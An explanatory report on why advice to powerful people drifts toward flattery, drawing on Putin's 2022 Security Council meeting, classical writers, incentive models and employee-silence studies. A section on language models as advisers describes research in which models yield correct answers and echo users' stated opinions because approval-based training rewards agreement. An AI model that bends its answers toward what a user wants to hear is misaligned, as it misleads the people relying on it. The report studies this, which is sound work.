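# Sycophancy toward the powerful, and how a decision-maker can get honest advice

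## What makes advice to the powerful unreliable

Leaders depend on others for most of what they know. A president reads intelligence summaries that someone else wrote, and a chief executive learns about a failing product from the managers responsible for it. Both now also put questions to AI systems. But leaders usually have power over their sources. They can promote or dismiss a person, and retrain or replace an AI system. Advice from such a source tends to drift toward what the leader would like to be true. This drift is called sycophancy, and writers on government have warned against it for more than two thousand years. Here, a leader is anyone who takes advice from a source they have power over, and an adviser is that source, whether a person or an AI model.

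On 21 February 2022 Vladimir Putin assembled Russia's Security Council in front of television cameras to discuss recognising two separatist regions of eastern Ukraine, Donetsk and Luhansk, as independent states. In the official transcript, the President of Russia's *Security Council meeting* (2022), he said the purpose was to listen to colleagues and outline future steps. He had already given them his own view, that an armed coup had brought Kyiv's government to power, that its shelling had tortured the people of the two regions for years, and that it had no plans to carry out the Minsk peace agreements. Then he called on the officials one at a time. When Dmitry Kozak, who had handled the Minsk talks, turned to the politics and economics of the regions, Putin told him to keep to the negotiations.

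Nerozzi (2022), in *Putin humiliates spy chief on world stage*, reported that Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, began by taking up a colleague's suggestion of giving Western partners "one last chance". According to Galeotti (2022), in *The Personal Politics of Putin's Security Council Meeting*, Naryshkin then said that he "will support" recognition of the regions, and Putin demanded to know whether he would support it or did support it. Flustered, Naryshkin said he was in favour of bringing the regions into Russia, although Putin had asked about recognising them. Nobody spoke when Putin asked whether anyone disagreed with his view of the situation, three days before Russia invaded Ukraine.

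A televised meeting is partly a performance, and the same officials may have spoken more freely in private. Galeotti, in an opinion piece written the next day, saw no reason to think the meeting was unrepresentative, but he was judging a closed system. Still, Naryshkin changed his answer twice in a single exchange as the president's impatience became clearer, though nothing about Ukraine or the West had changed.

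### A test for sycophancy

Sycophancy is advice that shifts toward what the leader wants to hear by more than the evidence warrants. Calling advice sycophantic therefore implies that the adviser would have said something different if the leader's wishes had not influenced them. This can be tested by keeping the evidence the same, changing only what the adviser thinks the leader wants, and seeing whether the advice changes.

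Plutarch addressed *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (translation of 1927), an essay on telling a flatterer from a friend, to a descendant of kings. In it he advised the powerful man to test a companion by pretending to change his mind. If he criticises a friend, a flatterer will say he has long disliked that person. If he later praises the same friend, the flatterer will share his pleasure. Plutarch wrote that his shadow was better at nodding along, and that he wanted a friend who decides for himself.

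Researchers now do much the same to language models, the AI systems that produce text and that lie behind chat assistants. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, put contested questions to six models and appended a hint of the user's opinion, once in favour of an answer and once against it, with everything else unchanged. If p₁ is the share of cases in which a model answers "yes" after a hint toward yes, and p₂ the share in which it answers "yes" after a hint toward no, their score is

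S = log₁₀((p₁ + τ) / (p₂ + τ)),

where τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A model that says yes 80% of the time after one hint and 40% after the other scores about 0.3; a tenfold difference scores 1. A score of zero means that the hint made no difference. It does not mean that the advice is good, since a model that says yes to everything also scores zero.

This comparison works only a few times with people, because an adviser remembers earlier conversations and may suspect a trap. A language model can start each conversation without memory of earlier ones, so a tester can repeat the comparison over hundreds of questions.

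The phrase "than the evidence warrants" matters because a leader's opinion can itself be evidence. Suppose an adviser gives a plan a 25% chance of success, or odds of one to three. The leader has seen reports that the adviser hasn't and is confident about the plan. If this leader is confident twice as often about sound plans as about unsound ones, the odds should rise to two to three, a 40% chance. An adviser who moves to 40% has listened to a better-informed person, while one who moves to 80% has added 40 points to please the leader. If the leader would have been just as confident about a bad plan, the estimate should stay at 25%.

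*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates unsupported yielding from rational updating by varying the user's follow-up. The user either names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, supplies a note containing real evidence, or offers the content of that note as a personal opinion. Giving up a correct answer under the bare challenge counts as unsupported yielding, while correcting a wrong answer in light of the note counts as rational. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, add that a change of answer must be judged by the support available at the time, whatever the outcome. By that standard, an adviser who gives in without support is sycophantic even if the new advice turns out to be right.

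By this standard, two people can give the same advice in the same meeting and only one of them be at fault. Galeotti took Nikolai Patrushev, the Security Council's secretary, for a true believer, who would presumably have been as hawkish with a reluctant president. The interior minister, Vladimir Kolokoltsev, went further and wanted to recognise the separatists' claim to territory beyond their current borders. Galeotti thought Kolokoltsev did this because he was politically weak, threatened by rivals, and needed to show his loyalty. Both judgments are interpretations, since nobody can test what either man would have told a different president.

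### Four forms, and three things that resemble them

The most visible form of sycophancy is flattery, or praise of the leader. Drawing on research into human communication, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a flatterer can keep the facts accurate and inflate only the evaluation. Agreeing with an opinion the leader has stated is different because it bears directly on the decision. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats praise and agreement as separate behaviours in language models, and examines only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance is not mistaken for sycophancy. Most work on AI sycophancy has concentrated on agreement, probably because endorsing a user's mistake spreads misinformation, as *BASIL* (2025) suggests.

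Silence means withholding a relevant fact or doubt without saying anything false, as everyone with reservations did in the Kremlin when Putin asked for objections. Selective evidence is subtler. It misleads through the choice of true statements, as when an intelligence chief reports the three sources who expect a quick victory and omits two who do not. Emphasis can also mislead. Kozak told the council that jobs in the Donbas, the wider region containing both territories, had soared and that there were two and a half times as many vacancies as unemployed people. He then mentioned that relocation incentives and the issuing of Russian passports ran counter to Russia's economic goals, and added that this was "just a comment".

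A tester can easily expose false agreement by changing the opinion the leader states and seeing whether the advice changes too. It is harder to catch an adviser who withholds information or reports it selectively, because the tester must also know what information the adviser had.

Loyalty, tact and deference can look like any of these. An official who argues against a plan, loses, and then carries it out faithfully has still given honest advice, because the loyalty applies to what the official does after the decision. Tact changes only the wording of advice. Plutarch compared a friend's frankness to honey, which stings a sore as it cleans it. A useful check on tact is whether the leader could repeat the bad news afterwards. Deference is more reasonable the more the leader knows about the question, as the arithmetic above shows. A general may rightly defer to a president about what a foreign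 head of state said on the phone, but has no such reason to defer about how many tanks will start.

### The path of advice

Advice can go wrong at several points between the adviser's knowledge and the leader's decision. Han Fei, a prince of the small Chinese state of Han, described most of them in a book in the third century BCE. He wrote it because he stuttered too badly to argue his case at court and his king ignored his letters.

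People rarely search hard for facts that will earn them no thanks, so advisers may never learn some bad news in a form they could report. They also choose which of the facts they do know to pass on. *Han Feizi*, in Watson's translation, warns that if a ruler reveals his desires, his ministers will put on "the mask that pleases him". Putin revealed his desires in his opening speech, before anyone else had spoken.

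The adviser's message then passes up through people who shorten and rewrite it with their own guesses about the leader in mind. Han Fei wrote that if the ruler relies on his ears, his subordinates will embellish what he hears. Galeotti recalls a former Russian intelligence officer telling him that the services had learned not to bring bad news to the tsar's table.

Even when a true report reaches a leader intact, how the leader receives it can depend on who gave it. In "The Difficulties of Persuasion", Han Fei tells of a rich man whose wall collapsed in the rain. His son and the old man next door both warned that thieves would get in, and that night they did. The family praised the son for his wisdom but suspected the neighbour. The Kremlin meeting was slightly similar. Naryshkin attributed the idea of giving the West a last chance to Patrushev, an associate of Putin's from the KGB, but Putin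 publicly rebuked Naryshkin, who had never belonged to the inner circle.

The last step is the adviser's reward. In another of Han Fei's stories, Duke Wu of Zheng secretly planned to attack the state of Hu and wanted its ruler off guard. He asked his ministers which state to attack, and one suggested Hu. Although the minister was right, the duke had him executed for the suggestion, and then attacked Hu. Anyone who watched would learn that giving honest advice can be dangerous, and would probably also be less willing to find things out, which is where the path begins.

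Han Fei advised rulers to hide their likes and dislikes, so that ministers would have nothing to imitate, and to compare what each minister proposed with what resulted, rewarding a match and punishing a mismatch. In "The Difficulties of Persuasion", he advised ministers to read the ruler's hidden motives, play up what he is proud of and gloss over his faults until they have won enough of his confidence to oppose him openly. On this view, some sycophancy is necessary if a minister is to be heard later. But a minister may never win that confidence, and until he does, the ruler acts on what he has heard. Han Fei never reached that point himself. The king of Qin admired his writings and received him with delight, but a minister, Li Si, cast doubt on his loyalty and sent poison to him in prison in 233 BCE.

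### Machiavelli's dilemma

If a ruler hides his intentions to avoid flattery, nobody can point out a flaw in his plans in time. In chapter 23 of *The Prince* (1513), Machiavelli describes the emperor Maximilian, who told nobody his plans and asked for no opinions on them. His courtiers learned of each plan only when he began to carry it out. They then obstructed it, and he gave way.

Machiavelli argued that a ruler can guard against flatterers only by letting people know that the truth will not offend him, but that once everyone may tell him the truth, they lose respect for him. The ruler must then choose between bad information and weaker authority, unless he allows only a few chosen advisers to speak freely, as Machiavelli proposed. The claim about lost respect is less well supported than the claim about flatterers. His chapter on flatterers gives no example of a ruler who lost respect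 by tolerating frank speech, and Maximilian's troubles came from secrecy and from giving way. Machiavelli does show why a leader might believe that frank speech weakens his authority and so discourage it, whether or not that belief is true.

### Language models as advisers

A language model gains fluency and information by learning to predict what comes next in a large body of text. Its developer then usually trains it on human feedback. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model toward answers that score well. Shapira and colleagues recount earlier findings that raters, and the models that imitate them, favour responses that affirm the user, so this training can reward agreement with a user who is wrong. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) likewise describes how developers aiming for helpfulness inadvertently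 train models to rank it above accuracy. Finally, the company or office that deploys the model can add a system prompt, which gives it standing instructions for every conversation. A ministry could use one to demand blunt criticism or to tell the model to support the minister's priorities.

An AI model resembles a dependent subordinate in that approval has shaped its behaviour and its owners can retrain or replace it if they dislike its answers. But power over the model is often divided between ordinary users, who can close the window or give a poor rating, and the developer, who controls the training. A leader who also owns the developer has both kinds of power.

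It is less clear that a model shares a courtier's motives of fear or ambition, since it may have neither. Du and colleagues regard human sycophancy as deliberate and AI sycophancy as a by-product of training data, objectives and design, but they assume, rather than show, that AI systems have no intentions. Shapira and colleagues offer something closer to evidence. They gave models factual questions together with a user's wrong answer, and said either that the user would see the reply or that only an independent grader would. The wrong answer influenced the models about equally in both cases. A courtier would presumably stop flattering if only the grader would see the reply, so the models look more like advisers who give too much weight to what they have just heard. Even so, training on approval could have instilled a habit that persists when the user won't see the reply, and answering multiple-choice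 questions differs from judging a leader's favourite plan.

These differences change which of the old warnings apply. Du and colleagues observe that AI sycophancy is mostly a reaction to positions the user has already stated, whereas a skilled courtier anticipates them. Han Fei's advice to conceal one's wishes may therefore work better on a model than on a minister who can guess them from a ruler's face. Machiavelli's worry about respect also applies less, because most conversations with a model are private and a leader doesn't lose standing by being corrected there.

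## How rewards and selection make agreement pay

An adviser can have good reason to agree with a leader even if the leader threatens nobody and sincerely wants the truth. This depends on how the leader decides whom to pay, promote and appoint. Economists and political scientists study this with formal models, in which they specify what each person knows and wants, then work out what a self-interested adviser would do. These models can show which arrangements reward agreement and which assumption would have to fail before honesty served the adviser better, but they cannot show how often real advisers behave that way.

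### Paying an adviser to match the leader

Much advice can never be checked against results. A minister who picks one pension reform never learns how the rejected one would have done. A leader who wants to reward careful work must then rely on subjective evaluation, judging the adviser by the leader's own opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this practice gives workers an incentive to conform to their supervisors' views. In his argument, the incentive comes from the firm's need to motivate effort, and it exists even if nobody enjoys flattery.

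The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* restates the argument in plain terms. A leader needs to know some number, such as the cost of a project, and has a rough estimate of it. An adviser can investigate and produce a better estimate, which becomes more accurate the harder the adviser works. Since nobody will ever learn the true number, the leader cannot pay for accuracy. But two estimates of the same thing tend to lie closer together when each is more accurate, so the leader can offer a bonus that grows as the adviser's report gets closer to the leader's own estimate. This works well if the adviser has no idea what the leader thinks, because the best way to get close to the leader's estimate is then to find the truth and report it.

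The trouble starts when the adviser gets a hint of the leader's estimate. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Prendergast's paper. Suppose the adviser investigates and estimates a cost of 40, with an error variance (the average squared error) of 4, so the estimate is typically off by about 2. The leader's estimate has an error variance of 16. The adviser has not seen it but has heard a remark suggesting that it is about 60. The remark is imprecise, which adds a variance of 5. Neither person knows anything else about the cost, and the errors are unrelated.

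An honest adviser would treat the remark as weak evidence about the cost. As a guide to the true figure it carries both the leader's error and its own, a variance of 21. Weighting each clue by the inverse of its variance gives

honest estimate = (40/4 + 60/21) / (1/4 + 1/21) = 43.2.

An adviser who wants the bonus has to guess the leader's number instead of the true one. For that purpose the investigation is the poorer clue, because it can differ from the leader's estimate through either person's error, a variance of 4 + 16 = 20. The remark misses the leader's estimate by a variance of only 5. So

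matching report = (40/20 + 60/5) / (1/20 + 1/5) = 56.

The first 3.2 points of movement, from 40 to 43.2, are justified, since the leader may know something. The other 12.8 are sycophancy.

A leader whose own estimate was 60, and who took the adviser's report of 56 for an independent finding, would settle on 56.8. The adviser's real finding would have brought the same leader down to 44. A leader who knows how the bonus works can try to infer the real finding from the report, but this restores very little of the lost information. The leader does not know exactly what the adviser heard in the corridor, and the calculation magnifies that uncertainty, so the inferred finding has an error variance of 84 instead of 4.

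The hint also defeats the purpose of the bonus. The table compares the careful adviser with a careless one whose finding has an error variance of 20, when both send the report that best matches the leader's estimate. It shows the average squared gap between the report and that estimate, which the leader pays to reduce.

| Adviser | Gap without a hint | Gap with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (error variance 4) | 20 | 4 |
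| Careless (error variance 20) | 36 | 4.4 |

Careful work narrows the gap by 16 without a hint but by only 0.4 with one, so the adviser is better off spending the week finding out what the leader thinks.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Suppose the adviser in the illustration also dislikes being wrong, and cares as much about staying close to the honest estimate as the bonus makes them care about staying close to the leader's. The report then falls halfway between the two, at 49.6. If the leader cuts the bonus to a quarter of its strength, the report drops to about 45.8. With no bonus, it matches the honest estimate of 43.2, but the leader has also stopped rewarding investigation. Weakening the bonus therefore makes the report more honest but reduces the adviser's effort. Prendergast also found that the incentive to conform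 is likely to make decisions more centralised. This makes sense if reports from below mostly repeat what the people at the top already believe, since those people then lose little by deciding alone.

This result follows from two assumptions, that no outside measure exists and that the adviser can learn the leader's view. Overcoming Bias uses the second to argue that Prendergast's account is incomplete. If it were complete, bosses would hide their opinions until the last moment, as Han Fei advised, but bosses with yes men usually make their opinions plain, as Putin did before calling on his council. The post suggests that these bosses want to display dominance, or that their own bosses will compare them with their subordinates and think less of a manager whose staff disagree. Both explanations are conjectures, but the second could be checked by seeing whether staff agree less with a manager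 whom nobody above is watching.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that this trade-off can be avoided. Under an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker both works hard and reports truthfully. The illustration suggests how this could be possible, though the scheme here is not theirs. The leader asks the adviser for two numbers, the finding and the hint, combines them into 56, and pays according to how close 56 is to the leader's estimate. The adviser now gains nothing by altering the 40. But careful work still narrows the gap by only 0.4, so the bonus would have to be about forty times as steep to produce the same effort. Few leaders pay advisers this way, so the more usable lesson may be to ask for the evidence separately from the conclusion.

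Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argued that because supervisors can indulge personal preferences when they judge staff, firms make pay less sensitive to performance, tie wages to jobs and allocate rewards by bureaucratic procedure. They regard these rules as inefficient after the fact but probably the best available response, partly because monitoring supervisors directly might create yes men. Competition among advisers can also create them. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, modelled employees who gather private information for an investment decision and compete for a prize that goes to the best-ranked. They found that competition can make these employees' decisions agree too closely with preconceived notions.

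A person who rates a language model's answers but can't check them is in much the same position as Prendergast's supervisor, and an opinion in the user's question serves as the hint.

### Backing plans that usually succeed

Rewarding advisers for results can also produce sycophants, although a leader who can see how a plan turned out no longer has to judge the advice against a private opinion. Axelrod and Page, two game theorists at the University of Michigan, showed this in *Rational sycophants and catastrophic risks* (2026). Their rational sycophant is an adviser who supports an action despite expecting it to be harmful, even though the leader rewards good advice and punishes bad advice equally.

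This can happen when a plan has a positive median and a negative mean: most of its possible outcomes are good, but the rare bad ones are so bad that the plan does harm on average. As an illustration, again with invented numbers, take a plan that gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 200 with probability 0.1. Its mean is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11.

The leader likes the plan and asks an adviser who knows these figures. The adviser gains one point of standing if the outcome supports the advice and loses one if it contradicts the advice. Backing the plan therefore earns the adviser 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, while opposing it loses 0.8 if the leader goes ahead anyway. So the adviser does best by recommending a plan on which the leader loses 11 on average.

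The harm in this example comes from a mismatch in what the adviser and the leader have at stake, even though the leader does not resent dissent and applies a rule that most people would call fair. The adviser's reward depends on whether the plan works, while the leader's result depends on how much it gains or loses. Under the one-point rule, an adviser can expect to gain by backing any plan with a better than even chance of success. With 10 to gain and 200 to lose, the leader should want a chance above 200/210, or about 95%. When a plan's chance of success falls between those two figures, the adviser benefits from backing it and the leader should reject it.

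A penalty for failure more than nine times the reward for success would remove the temptation in this case, but it is hard to impose. An adviser can lose a job only once, and after a large enough disaster the leader may be unable to dismiss anybody. To set the penalty, the leader would also have to know roughly how likely the disaster was, which is what the adviser was supposed to report.

Success doesn't expose the adviser either. Suppose the leader thinks it equally likely that the plan is the harmful one or a sound one with the same stakes but only a 1% chance of the loss. A success is 99% likely under the sound plan and 90% likely under the harmful one, so one success should raise the leader's confidence that the plan is sound from 50% to about 52%. If the leader could repeat the plan, ten successes in a row would raise it to 72%, and the harmful plan would produce such a run about a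 third of the time. Anyone who had correctly warned against the harmful plan would then have looked wrong ten times, so a leader who promotes on results would promote the sycophant. Axelrod and Page draw the same conclusion about long-tailed distributions, in which rare outcomes are extreme. The leader learns so little from a single outcome that they may be unable to tell rational sycophancy from wise counsel.

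The leader also learns nothing from the advice itself. The value of a recommendation depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the recommendation is if the plan is good than if it is bad. A rational sycophant is equally likely to recommend the plan in either case, so the ratio is 1.

According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026), Page doubted that anyone could have a rational reason for sycophancy until he and Axelrod worked through the logic. Their historical examples include the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Vietnam War and General Motors' decision to keep a flawed ignition switch. The model shows only that supporting these decisions could have been rational given the advisers' incentives. Advisers who misjudged the risk would have given the same advice, so to show rational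 sycophancy, a historian would need evidence that particular advisers privately expected harm. Axelrod also applies the idea to the attacks on Ukraine and Iran, and says that the Russian and American presidents have both rewarded agreement and punished dissent. If so, their advisers have a simpler reason to agree, which doesn't depend on a lopsided distribution of outcomes.

Axelrod and Page mainly propose judging advisers by the depth and coherence of what they contribute, instead of rewarding and punishing them by outcomes. They concede that this is difficult, because leaders can't help rewarding advice that turned out well. Depth and coherence are also matters of opinion, and the leader's opinion is the one that counts. A leader who follows this recommendation therefore replaces the problem of rewarding outcomes with Prendergast's problem of subjective evaluation, since an adviser who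 knows what the leader believes will know which arguments the leader will find coherent.

Axelrod and Page's second proposal, a formal procedure that requires advisers to consider the worst case, looks more robust. Anyone can check whether a memo names the worst outcome and gives its probability, whatever the leader thinks of the plan. Had the adviser in the illustration written down a 10% chance of losing 200, the leader could have calculated the plan's expected value. A rational sycophant could write 2% instead, since any figure below about 4.8% makes the plan look worthwhile. One outcome would not refute that figure, but a scoring rule, which grades probability forecasts against results, could do so over many forecasts. The sycophant would at least have to state something false, where before it was enough to say "go ahead". Axelrod and Page also recommend changing the culture so that advisers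 are predisposed to be honest. That would work if a leader could do it, but their model doesn't show how, because it describes advisers who respond to rewards.

### Why insecure rulers choose mediocre aides

Leaders also choose their advisers, and a ruler who fears betrayal may deliberately choose poor ones.

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin made this argument in *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011). A vizier was a sultan's chief minister, and they use the word for any ruler's right-hand man. In their model, an outside enemy threatens the ruler, and the vizier must decide whether to betray the ruler to that enemy. A competent vizier is better at judging which enemies will win, so he is more dangerous to the ruler even if he is no greedier than an incompetent one.

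An example invented for this report shows how this works. Half of the enemies who approach the vizier are strong and will win if he joins them. The other half are weak and will lose even with his help. He gains 10 by joining a winner, loses 30 by joining a loser, and gets nothing for staying loyal. A dull vizier can't tell strong enemies from weak ones, so betrayal would bring him 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 on average, and he stays loyal. A sharp vizier can tell, so he joins only the strong enemies and gains 10 each time. The two men want the same things, and only the dull one's ignorance keeps him loyal. Harsher punishment wouldn't deter the sharp vizier, because he never joins a plot that fails.

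Now suppose the sharp vizier's better work is worth 3 to the ruler, and losing power would be a loss of 20. The ruler gains from hiring talent only if the chance that a strong enemy will turn up is below 15%. A secure ruler can therefore benefit from good advice, while an insecure one, who arguably needs it more, does better with a loyal mediocrity. This argument depends on the assumption that the judgement which makes a vizier useful also helps him see when to change sides. A ruler who found a brilliant engineer with no feel for politics would avoid the trade-off.

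In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called the model a "toy model" and compared it to the simplified atom taught in school physics. He thought it gave a rough idea of how things work, but that such models are often impractical for precise forecasts.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, came to a similar conclusion without assuming that competent aides have special insight into plots. In his model, a subordinate does a job such as running economic policy and also chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival. If the dictator falls, a subordinate who loses his post may find another under the next dictator. A capable finance minister can reasonably count on this, while a mediocre one has more to lose from a change of ruler and is therefore more loyal. Dictators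 who care about economic performance hire abler people and have shorter tenures as a result. A dictator who gives more weight to the future has more reason to protect his own survival, so he hires incompetent aides more often. Zakharov notes that the model fits the observation that longer tenures do not go with better economic performance.

Neither model is about advice as such, but their implications for it are discouraging. An aide whom nobody else would employ has the most to lose by annoying the ruler, and he also knows less. Suppose the careless adviser from the earlier illustration, with an error variance of 20, replaces the careful one and has the same finding of 40 and the same hint of 60. His best honest estimate is 49.8, because a poorly informed person should give more weight to the leader's view, and his best matching report is 57.6. The gap between honesty and sycophancy shrinks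 from 12.8 points to about 8, which makes it harder for the ruler to tell them apart. A ruler who fills the court with such people may hear a lot of sincere agreement that is worth very little.

The trade-off differs from one autocrat to another. *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, by Gehlbach, describes a paper in progress with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which a ruler can govern without a vizier, and any vizier he appoints may try to seize power. An incompetent ruler may then trust nobody enough to appoint one, a case they associate with Idi Amin. Most rulers who do appoint a vizier avoid both the very weak and the very able, as Stalin did with Molotov. A highly competent ruler can risk a highly competent vizier, as Atatürk could. The pattern suggests that the rulers who most need correction are the least able to keep anyone around who could provide it, though one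 historical figure for each type only illustrates the theory and doesn't test it.

It is unclear how far this applies outside dictatorships. Elected ministers and chief executives rarely have to worry about a coup, though a talented deputy may want their job. Leaders probably fear such rivals less when losing office is unlikely to get them killed.

### Reputation, shared goals and shared opinions

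Advisers also care about how they look to people other than the leader, and that can make them too cautious. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) models an adviser who shares the organisation's goals but also wants to seem competent. For example, an engineer might have to decide whether to recommend a technology that nobody has run at scale. If she recommends it, her name is on the record, so her reputation rises if it succeeds and falls if it fails. If she gives safe advice instead, nobody sees what the organisation missed, and her reputation doesn't change. For a project that is only just worth trying, the expected effect on her reputation is negative, so she holds back some projects that the organisation would have approved.

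Their cheapest remedy is to insure the adviser against bad luck by compensating her after a failure. This insurance could be a job guarantee or a review of whether the decision was defensible when she made it. Suppose, again for illustration, that the engineer needs an extra 0.1 in expected reward before she will propose a project with an even chance of success. A payment of 0.2 is enough, whether she gets it for success or for failure. But she also proposes projects that she is surer of, so perhaps 70% of her proposals succeed. The organisation would then pay an average of 0.14 per proposal if it rewarded success, and 0.06 if it compensated failure. The success bonus costs more because it goes mostly to proposals she would have made anyway.

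The same protection would be a mistake with a rational sycophant. If the adviser in the earlier example lost nothing when the plan failed, backing it would be worth 0.9 instead of 0.8. The two models give different results because their assumptions about the adviser's stake and about silence differ. Lukyanov and colleagues give the engineer a stake in proportion to the organisation's, so she already loses more when it does, and they let her stay silent without harming her reputation. Axelrod and Page's adviser has the same amount at stake in a small gain as in a catastrophe, and must support or oppose a plan that the leader has already put forward. One organisation could easily have both problems, with people who are reckless in backing the boss's project and timid about proposing their own. Lukyanov and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that advisers who privately know how able they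 are may take too many risks instead of too few.

Sharing the leader's goals does not guarantee honest advice either. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, study an adviser who ranks the projects as the leader does. The two differ only over doing nothing, which the leader values and the adviser does not. A chief executive who wants the board to fund some project, preferably the best one, is such an adviser.

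In their example, project one is worth either 1 or 7 and project two either 4 or 6, all equally likely, and only the adviser knows the values. Suppose doing nothing is worth 5.2 to the leader. If the adviser always named the better project, a recommendation of project one would mean it was worth 7, so the leader would accept. A recommendation of project two would mean it was worth 4 or 6, or 5 on average, so the leader would refuse. Knowing this, the adviser, who prefers a poor project to none, is tempted to name project one even when it is worth 1.

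The two sides reach a balance in which the adviser sometimes panders. When the values are 1 and 4, the adviser names the worse project a third of the time. Because the adviser now recommends project two less often when it is worth only 4, the project's expected value when recommended rises to exactly 5.2. The leader accepts that recommendation one time in four and averages 5.75 overall. If doing nothing had been worth slightly less than 5, the leader would have accepted every recommendation, the adviser would have been truthful, and the average would have been 6. A better alternative can therefore leave the leader worse off, because the adviser has to work harder to persuade the leader.

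The distortion here comes from the leader's power to say no and the adviser's knowledge of which proposals look good. The adviser neither fears the leader nor wants a reward from them. Che and colleagues show that whenever pandering occurs, the leader would do better to hand the decision to the adviser. In the example, doing so brings the average back up to 6. This remedy depends on the two agreeing about which project is best, and a leader can seldom be sure of that.

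Professional pride pushes advisers toward the honest estimate instead, as the adviser who disliked being wrong showed. In some workplaces it may even reward dissent. One reader of Overcoming Bias replied that disagreeing with management was more fashionable where he had worked, and guessed that engineers like to look cleverer than people in suits. His anecdote is about some unusual offices, but it is a fair objection to any model in which only the boss's approval counts.

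Some advisers agree with the leader because they believe the same things, as Galeotti thought Patrushev did. A leader can surround himself with such people without rewarding anyone for distorting a report. For example, five candidates might honestly estimate a cost at 32, 37, 40, 45 and 53. A leader who believes it is 60 and appoints the two who seem soundest to him will probably choose the last two, whose estimates average 49. The average for all five is 41.4. Neither adviser has flattered him, and both would give the same estimate to a leader who believed the cost was 20. Changing their rewards would not change their advice, because the bias comes from his choice of advisers.

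## How fear stops bad news on its way up

Other advisers disagree with the leader but keep quiet. Silence can seem reasonable to each of them, even when everyone in the organisation would be better off if somebody spoke.

### Who pays for a warning

Suppose an engineer thinks a product launch has a 10% chance of failing, which would cost her company $100 million, and that a warning from her would have a 20% chance of stopping the launch. Speaking up would then save the company $2 million on average (0.1 × 0.2 × $100 million). A failed launch would cost her personally only about $50,000 in bonuses and job prospects, so her own expected benefit from speaking up is $1,000. If she also sees a 5% chance that her boss will resent the warning, and thinks this would cost her $200,000 in lost promotions, her expected loss from speaking up is $10,000. She stays quiet because a warning would lose her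 $9,000 on average, even though it would save the company $2 million.

These figures are invented, but they show how a small fear can suppress a valuable warning. Timing makes this worse, because the engineer takes the risk as soon as she speaks, while the benefit comes months later and may go unnoticed, since nobody sees the failure she prevented. If four colleagues know about the same fault, they may also each expect another to report it.

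Conscience and professional pride lead some people to speak up despite their fear. Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy company Enron, raised concerns about its finances before it collapsed in 2001. She later testified that knowledge of the shaky finances was widespread, but that the company had a culture of intimidation.

### Reluctance without a boss

People hesitate to pass on bad news even to someone who has no power over them. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser demonstrated this in 1970 and called it the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to rule out other explanations, such as a working relationship with the recipient or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message. Participants learned that another participant, who had not yet arrived, should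 call home about either good or bad news. Participants were more willing to pass on the good news.

Later experiments found the same reluctance but pointed to different causes. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), one woman in each of 165 pairs gave the other good or bad news. The messengers were reluctant to give bad news to friends and strangers alike, and the results fitted best with a wish to protect their own image. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment in which 309 people had to give good or bad news in person, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to give bad news whatever the channel, but their reluctance looked more like a private fear of distressing the recipient. A leader would presumably need a different remedy for each cause. An anonymous channel protects the messenger's image, while a calm reaction to earlier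 bad news makes distress seem less likely.

In the field experiment *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers deliberately lost postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. People who found the cards returned more of those with good news for the recipient than bad news, though only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The finders were anonymous, so they had almost no reason to fear punishment. Advisers probably start with some of this reluctance, and the leader's power over them adds to it.

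### What employees keep from their bosses

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell a superior about an issue they thought was important. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up in their current organisation.

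People most commonly kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Another 35% had kept quiet about faults in how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it, and 22.5% about disagreement with its policies or decisions. A man at a non-profit said that when its research had flaws, the staff generally said nothing to the project directors.

The employees gave these reasons, and most gave more than one:

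| Reason for silence | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or junior position | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| An organisation closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Concern about harming someone else | 20% |
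| An unsupportive or unapproachable boss | 20% |

More people worried about being labeled negatively or damaging their relationships than about retaliation. Milliken and colleagues suggest that these fears are connected. Once colleagues think of someone as a troublemaker, they see even that person's ordinary questions as attempts to cause trouble. They share less information and cooperate less, so the person's work and then their career suffer, even if the boss punishes no one.

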